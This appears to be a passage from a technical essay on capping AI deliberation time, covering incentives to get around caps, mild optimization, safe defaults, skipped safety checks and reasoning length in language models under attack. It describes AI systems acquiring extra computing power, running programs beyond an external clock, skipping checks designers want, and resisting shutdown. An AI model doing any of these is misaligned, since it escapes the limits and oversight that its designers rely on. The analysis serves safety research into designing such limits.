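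The marginal value of extra time is higher under tighter caps. It is 0.30 per second under a one-second cap, 0.07 under a four-second cap and 0.003 under a ten-second cap. It also rises in proportion to the stakes. The gain from getting around a cap is therefore largest when a designer severely limits a system's time on important decisions.

A system charged per second can still gain this way. It chooses to stop after two seconds, when the total charge is 0.37 and its net value is 0.26. With a source that charged 0.05 per second, it would net 0.67. A system that faces random interruptions gains by delaying them, since doubling the average time before an interruption to four seconds raises its average quality from 0.50 to 0.67. Only a system with an aspiration level has nothing to gain from more time, and only once it has reached that level.

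### What the standard models leave out

Most models of metareasoning give the agent no cheaper source of computing time. Russell and Subramanian treat the machine as fixed, so no program can exchange it for a faster one. Russell and Wefald, in defining the value of computation, assume that computing affects the world outside the agent only by taking time. Neither assumption holds for a system that rents a second computer.

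*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that the usual picture of an agent exchanging actions and observations with an environment omits the agent's own hardware, which a real agent might modify to gain computing power. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) argues that an agent that models the effects of its own limits will act to increase its computing resources. Such an agent can't work out exactly what it would conclude with more computing power, because that calculation needs the power it lacks. Hibbard proposes that the agent learn an approximate model of itself. In the two-second example, the system only needs to have learned that longer runs tend to give better answers, not what answer it would reach in the third second.

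Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, model resources explicitly. They divide the universe into regions, where the agent's actions may use or produce resources. They prove that if the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, every optimal plan takes resources from it, as long as taking them yields at least as many resources as it uses and the resources make a better outcome possible elsewhere. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most the agent could lose in that region.

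The agent in this proof finds the best plan without effort, so it has no need for computing power as such. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that bounded agents may have an extra incentive to acquire it, but we can't tell from their model when a particular bounded agent would start.

### The case that limited effort makes a system milder

Some AI safety researchers hope to build systems that achieve their goals fairly well, with plans that are clever enough but not as clever as possible. Taylor and colleagues (2016) call this mild optimization and list it among eight open research problems.

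Limits on computation already keep some systems from optimizing too hard. Developers often stop training a model early so that it doesn't fit its training data too closely. Makers of computer games restrict how deeply a chess program searches so that people can enjoy playing against it. Taylor and colleagues regard the restricted search as a way to cope with a goal that is hard to specify, which is to challenge the player but not too much. They also say that many AI systems are mild only because they lack resources, and that designers can rely on this less and less as the systems improve.

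In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle a very wide range of tasks, may need only limited cognitive power if it carries out only limited tasks. Its designers can then avoid running a dangerous search at all, which is safer than running it and trying to ensure that it returns an acceptable answer. *Task-directed AGI*, from Arbital, a reference site that covers AI safety, describes a system that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort.

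A cap prevents extreme plans only if they take longer to find than moderate ones. Taylor and colleagues describe a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips and to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many paper clips as physically possible, which easily meets that threshold.

A small budget can also make a plan look better than it is. In *Bounded Morality* (2026), an agent's computing budget limits which individuals and interactions its model includes and how far ahead the model follows consequences. The agent then takes the action that looks best in this model, so it may choose a more harmful action than it would with a larger budget.

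### The broomstick and the cauldron

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* shows how a goal that looks limited can still reward unlimited effort. In a Disney cartoon, a sorcerer's apprentice orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gets a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one place and a limited time, and its utility can't exceed 1. But the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full enough, because its camera might be faulty. Another bucket always raises the probability that it is a little, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop.

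Suppose the broomstick is 99% sure the cauldron is full when it first looks full, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. If its only limit is a 1 p.m. deadline, it pours until then. If each bucket carries a penalty of 0.001, it pours three more, which add 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125 to its expected utility, and stops because a fourth would add only 0.0006. If it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95, it can stop at once.

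The acceptance threshold allows the broomstick to stop but doesn't forbid flooding the workshop, since that plan passes too. Arbital's *Mild optimization* notes that a system accepting any good enough plan may also accept one that replaces it with a maximizer or builds a more powerful system to do the job. Building that system might even take less effort than doing the job directly. The amount of computation a system does is therefore an unreliable measure of how extreme its results will be.

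One proposal limits how selective the system is instead of how long it computes. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer ranks its possible actions and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the system picked at random from the whole set. If a random action does 0.0001 units of harm on average, the quantilizer does at most 0.01 on average, however much it computes. The difficulty is finding a set of actions in which a random choice is safe but a random choice from the top 1% is likely to accomplish the task.

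### The case that resources remain useful

A bounded-optimal program does as well as any program can on its machine, but a better machine might let another program do better. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently unless designers explicitly counteract this. Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess, which has a reason to acquire more computing power because it would help the robot win more games.

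The same reasoning applies to algorithms. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) says that a system that wants to play good chess should try to improve its algorithms if this would make it play better. A system can do this without breaking a cap. Suppose it has 1,000 decisions to make, with two seconds for each, and could double its rate of progress by using the time for some early decisions to improve its algorithm. The quality of each later decision would rise from 0.63 to 0.86, so total quality would be higher even if the system had to give up the first 268 decisions entirely.

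*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds a "resource balance principle" that an agent should divide its resources so that a little more would be equally useful in every part of the system. A cap on deliberation upsets this balance. If another second of deliberation is worth 0.18 and another second of physical work 0.05, the agent gains by using some of its physical work to get more computation, for example by operating a second computer.

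Designers could try to block such routes one by one. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that a capable system would treat barriers to modifying itself as problems to solve. It might, for example, build another program to do computations it couldn't do itself.

This argument applies only to a system that can act to get more computing power, can recognize what that action achieves, and gains more from the extra computation than it gives up to get it. Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter meets none of these conditions because it has no means of getting a faster chip. An agent with internet access and money to spend may meet all three. It can rent computers, so the bounded-optimal program for its environment may be one that does. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring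 failures of deployed AI agents, though a poor stopping rule could cause this without any attempt to get around a limit.

### Removing the incentive

A designer could penalize the system for all computation done on its behalf, including work by rented computers, programs it has written and other agents it has hired. Moving work elsewhere would then not reduce the penalty. But the designer has to anticipate every way the system could get computation done elsewhere, and the system still gains from anything that lowers the penalty.

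An aspiration level removes the gain from extra quality, but it has to apply throughout the system. Arbital's page on tasks points out that a broomstick with a limited goal might still contain a subprocess that tries to maximize memory efficiency. Yudkowsky sees a similar obstacle to limited AI in general, since more cognitive power is useful for so many purposes that designers would have to remove the incentive to seek it almost everywhere.

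Taylor and colleagues suggested in 2016 that if designers could build systems that don't try to modify themselves or move their computation elsewhere, they might be able to adjust a system's capabilities until it could achieve only good enough results. A cap could then work as intended. But Taylor and colleagues knew of no satisfactory way to remove a system's incentives to do these things.

One approach is to compensate the system for stopping. In the running example, a system that stops after t seconds is e^(−0.5t) short of perfect quality. If the designer adds this amount to its utility, a system that has worked the whole time gets a total of 1 whenever it has to stop, so it gains nothing by delaying. For a stop at two seconds, the right amount is 0.37. If the designer adds only 0.20, the system still gains by running longer, and if the designer adds 0.50, it gains by getting someone to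 stop it. Taylor and colleagues describe the same difficulty with rewarding a system for shutting down when people want it to, because the reward gives it an incentive to make them want this.

### Stopping the system from outside

Another reply is to let something outside the agent decide when it stops. Foster observes that operating systems already do this with ordinary programs, imposing resource limits and ending a program without weighing the value of continuing. Foster considers this a gap, because AI agents need budgets connected to their goals. But it can be an advantage for a designer who wants a firm cap. A system that overestimates the value of further thought will run too long if its only limit is a penalty on computation, but an external timer will still stop it on time.

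The outside mechanism can be a clock or a separate controller, like the one Wen and colleagues trained for language models. A controller can allow more time for hard problems, but the designer then relies on its decisions, and a capable system might learn what makes the controller allow more.

The shadow price stays the same when an outside clock, rather than the system, determines when computation stops. A system stopped after two seconds would still gain 0.18 per second from more time, so the clock has to be beyond its control. The clock must also stop all of the system's computation, including any program it has started on another computer, which would keep running if only the original process were stopped.

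## What a capped system returns and which checks it omits

A time limit that stops all of a system's computation can itself cause harm. On a drone, the same processor may be planning the route and keeping the rotors balanced. Stopping both tasks makes the drone fall, whereas stopping only the planner leaves it without a new route.

### Stopping a computation and stopping an action

A computer can pause a search and resume it later with almost no loss. Dean and Boddy contrast this with jobs in a workshop, where a worker who switches tasks may have to change tools or walk to another station. Their anytime algorithms can be interrupted while choosing an action, but the action itself can't be interrupted as freely. The robot at the belt can stop classifying a part at any moment, but if it stops while swinging the part toward a bin, its arm may block the belt.

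An action can have a performance profile too, and the profile may dip below zero. Suppose a software agent is converting a company's customer records to a new format. The finished job is worth 1 and an untouched file 0, but a half-converted file is worth −5 because no program can read all of it. If the chance of an interruption partway through is p, starting the job is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 5 = 1 − 6p

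so the agent should start only if p is below one in six. The designer can remove the dip by having the agent convert a copy and swap the files at the end. An interruption then leaves the old records intact.

Physical actions can rarely be carried out on a copy, so an interruptible system that acts in the world must always have enough time, energy and computation left to reach a harmless state. A drone that needs 40 seconds to land and has a ten-minute battery must start landing by 9 minutes and 20 seconds, whatever its planner is doing, and any cap on its deliberation must exempt the computation needed to land.

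Standing still may be harmful. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* points out that a drone uses power to hold its position. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (2023) describes a harder case, a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where the low sun casts large, fast-moving shadows. The rover needs at least intermittent sunlight, so a spot that is safe for a short stop may be fatal for a long one. An agent can sometimes reduce this risk by planning where to stop. In *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2026) train an agent to choose where to think as well as when and how. It beat several simpler methods on two families of problems.

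A cap also increases the risk that an agent will act before its plan is complete. If the agent reaches the cap after taking the first irreversible step, it is committed without a plan for the remaining steps.

### Choosing a default

Dean and Boddy's model includes a "null reaction," which takes no time and has a utility of 0. A one-shot program returns it until the real answer is ready. Doing nothing is reasonable for a robot if the objects it ignores just drop off a conveyor belt, but it is the worst option for many systems.

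Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter has a better default, which is to reject the letter. Each letter can go to the right bin, the wrong bin or the reject bin, or it can jam the machine if the next letter arrives before it is sorted. To prevent jams, they add a rule that recommends rejection and takes no time to run, so the machine has an acceptable action ready before it starts reading. This works only if a signal announces each new letter and the machine can act at once. If moving a letter to the reject bin took a second, the signal would have to come a second earlier.

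The value of the default also determines which hasty answers are worth acting on. Suppose sending a letter to the right bin is worth 1, the wrong bin 0 and the reject bin 0.7. The one-second network reads 59% of zip codes correctly, so the machine does better to reject a letter than to act on that network's answer. The two-second network reads 83% correctly and is worth using. If rejection were worth 0.4, the one-second network would be worth using too.

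Russell and Subramanian suggest giving a bounded agent several increasingly sophisticated defaults. If rejection is worth 0.4 and letters arrive at random, ten seconds apart on average, a machine that runs only the three-second network rejects 26% of them. Running the one-second network first reduces this to 10%.

Safe defaults don't necessarily lower performance. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) tested agents that operate software through its screen. Relaxing either the fail-safe defaults or supervision made the agents succeed less often and use more time and tokens. Removing the cap on attempts to recover from errors raised success slightly, but the agents used far more time and tokens.

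### How good rationing drops a safety check

Suppose that an agent can run a check before it acts. The check costs 0.1 in lost work on the task and has a 2% chance of preventing a harm. The harm counts as 1 in the agent's objective and 20 in the designer's. The value of the check is

- for the agent, 0.02 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.08
- for the designer, 0.02 × 20 − 0.1 = +0.30

The agent skips the check without making any mistake in its metareasoning. A more accurate estimate of the value of computation would make it skip the check more reliably. A cruder agent that ran every check on a fixed schedule would serve the designer better.

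Under a cap, the cost of a check depends on how tight the cap is. Take a system whose answer has a quality of 1 − e^(−0.5t) after t seconds of work on the task, and a check that takes half a second. With a cap of T seconds, running the check lowers the quality by

e^(−0.5(T − 0.5)) − e^(−0.5T) = 0.284 × e^(−0.5T)

With a two-second cap, running the check lowers the task's quality by 0.10, as in the example. The agent runs the check only if this loss is below 0.02, which requires a cap of more than 5.3 seconds. The designer would accept a loss of up to 0.40, which is more than the check can ever cause. Tightening the cap from six seconds to five therefore removes a check that the designer wants. With the five-second cap, running the check would have lowered the quality only from 0.92 to 0.89.

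People ration checks in the same way. Jeffrey Biesiadecki describes how the drivers of NASA's Mars rovers decided when to use them. The rovers could assess the terrain and measure their own movement from camera images, but often needed two or three minutes to process each pair. The drivers relied on these checks on difficult terrain, such as slopes of 15 to 30 degrees. They skipped these checks where they judged the terrain benign, to save time and energy and cover more ground that day. Unlike the agent in the example, which counts only a twentieth of the harm, the drivers had every reason to count the loss of a rover in full.

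### Putting the check back

The designer can give the harm its full weight in the agent's objective, so that the agent also values the check at 0.30. Any weight above 5 makes the agent run the check. But the agent still has to estimate the chance of harm, and if it estimates 0.4% instead of 2%, it will value the check at −0.02 and skip it. An agent that values computations myopically may also skip two checks that reveal a fault only when both are run.

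An agent can't weigh harms that its model leaves out. In UMass Amherst research published in 2022, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar treat such gaps as inevitable in the open world. Their agents use feedback, either from people or from their own exploration, to learn a penalty for side effects.

A second remedy is a separate budget that the agent can use only for checks. The check then takes nothing from the task, so even a benefit of 0.02 justifies running it. Saisubramanian and colleagues use a related limit called "slack", which is how much expected task reward the agent may give up to avoid side effects. In the example, a slack of 0.1 would allow the check, but 0.05 would not.

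With a separate budget, the agent still decides which checks to run. Suppose there is time for only one, and a second check has a 3% chance of preventing a harm that counts as 1 for both the agent and the designer. The agent prefers the second check because it values that check at 0.03 and the first at 0.02. The designer then gains 0.03 but forgoes the 0.40 the first check would have provided.

The designer can also make the check compulsory, so that the agent can't act until the check has finished. The table shows the designer's net gain from each remedy, compared with an agent that never runs the check. Time in the separate budget is unavailable for the task whether or not the agent uses it.

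| True chance of preventing harm | Agent's estimate | Harm in the objective | Separate budget | Compulsory check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | −0.08 | −0.08 |

Changing the objective works best when the agent's estimates are good, because the agent then skips the checks the designer would also skip. A compulsory check is safer when the estimates are poor, but it wastes time on harmless decisions. If one decision in ten carries the 2% risk and the rest carry none, checking every decision loses 0.06 per decision on average, while checking only the risky ones gains 0.03. Someone therefore has to define which decisions are risky, and the agent must not be able to reclassify them. If a compulsory check hasn't finished by the deadline, the system should fall back on its default.

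Some safety rules are stricter than an expected-value calculation. Everett (2026), in *An Expected Value Approach to "As Safe as Reasonably Practicable"*, explains that NASA considers a system safe enough only when making it safer would disproportionately reduce performance. Suppose that a loss is disproportionate if it exceeds three times the benefit. A check with a benefit of 0.40 would then remain mandatory for any loss up to 1.20, while the designer's calculation would drop it once the loss exceeded 0.40.

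Sifat, Deng and colleagues use a similar ranking to score a robot's computing tasks in *A Safety-Performance Metric Enabling Computational Awareness in Autonomous Robots*. Their metric ensures safety first and only then rewards better performance. It treats timely computation as critical to safety, since a collision warning is useless after the collision.

### Separate safety processes

The designer can also have a separate part of the system, rather than the part that does the task, decide whether to run checks. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* recommends separating the component that limits risk from the one that optimizes utility, though it says this isn't always necessary. *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes running safety processes alongside the main task.

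If these safety processes have their own processor, their checks take no time from the task. On a shared processor, the designer still has to decide how much time they get, as with any separate budget. The task process and a safety process may also output different actions, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them. If the task process made that choice according to its own objective, the original problem would return.

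An earlier design, from *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, interrupts the task instead. A self-driving car's model of the road has to leave things out. When the car meets a situation the model doesn't cover, the system suspends its main decision process and either runs an exception handler written for such cases or hands control to a human operator. The researchers tested the system in a driving simulation and on a working prototype vehicle. Suspending the main process is safe only if something else can control the car in the meantime.

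A system can also learn when to intervene. Lazarus and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, modeled this choice as a Markov decision process and trained a controller to make it. The learned controller consistently beat a hand-designed one. The designer must still specify how bad the harm is, because the controller learns from rewards that the designer sets.

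### Does more reasoning make language models harder to attack?

A language model may use part of its reasoning to check whether a request or a document is meant to make it break its rules. This is also a safety check, and a token cap can cut it short.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer while under attack. They did not train the models against the attacks or adjust the reasoning to the type of attack. Longer reasoning made a variety of attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell toward zero. There were important exceptions, including settings where longer reasoning did not make the models more reliable.

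Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests.

These benefits assume that attackers can't see the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues made it visible, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One reason may be that a longer text has more chances to include something the model should not reveal. If every thousand tokens had an independent 1% chance of this, the risk for ten thousand tokens would be almost 10%. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because attackers may still extract it, and models that use tools while they reason can remain vulnerable.

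*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, which would explain why the benefit varies. Models already trained to resist attacks should then gain the most from reasoning longer, and tests on several kinds of models and attacks supported this. Developers can't count on a larger token budget to protect a model with little such training.

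All these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The results suggest that a tighter cap on reasoning tends to make a model easier to attack if its reasoning is hidden, and can make it harder to attack if its reasoning is public. Reasoning length can also affect other parts of safety. Gema and colleagues found that longer reasoning made one model less willing to accept being switched off.

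### When a tighter cap is safer

Designers cap deliberation partly because a longer search may find more extreme plans. Suppose this risk adds 0.05 to the designer's expected harm for each second of work on the task, and the half-second check prevents a separate expected harm of 0.40. The table gives the total expected harm.

| Cap | Agent decides whether to check | Check is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
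| 6 s | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 s | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 2 s | 0.50 | 0.08 |

If the check is required, every reduction in the cap makes the system safer. If the agent decides whether to run the check, the six-second cap is the safest of the three, because it is the only one that leaves enough time for the agent to choose to run it. Lowering the cap below five seconds makes the system slightly safer, but the 0.40 from skipping the check remains.

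The result depends on how dangerous the search is. If each second of search added 0.5 to the expected harm instead of 0.05, the total would be 2.75 with a six-second cap and 1.40 with a two-second cap, even though the agent skips the check under the shorter cap. A tighter cap makes a system safer when shortening the search avoids more harm than the dropped checks would have prevented.

A cap on deliberation can also lead an agent to learn by acting. A warehouse robot with enough time could simulate whether a shelf will hold a heavy box. With a tighter cap, it may learn more per second of computation by putting the box on the shelf and watching. The designer then needs to limit what the robot may try without a simulation and give it a safe place to put the box down.
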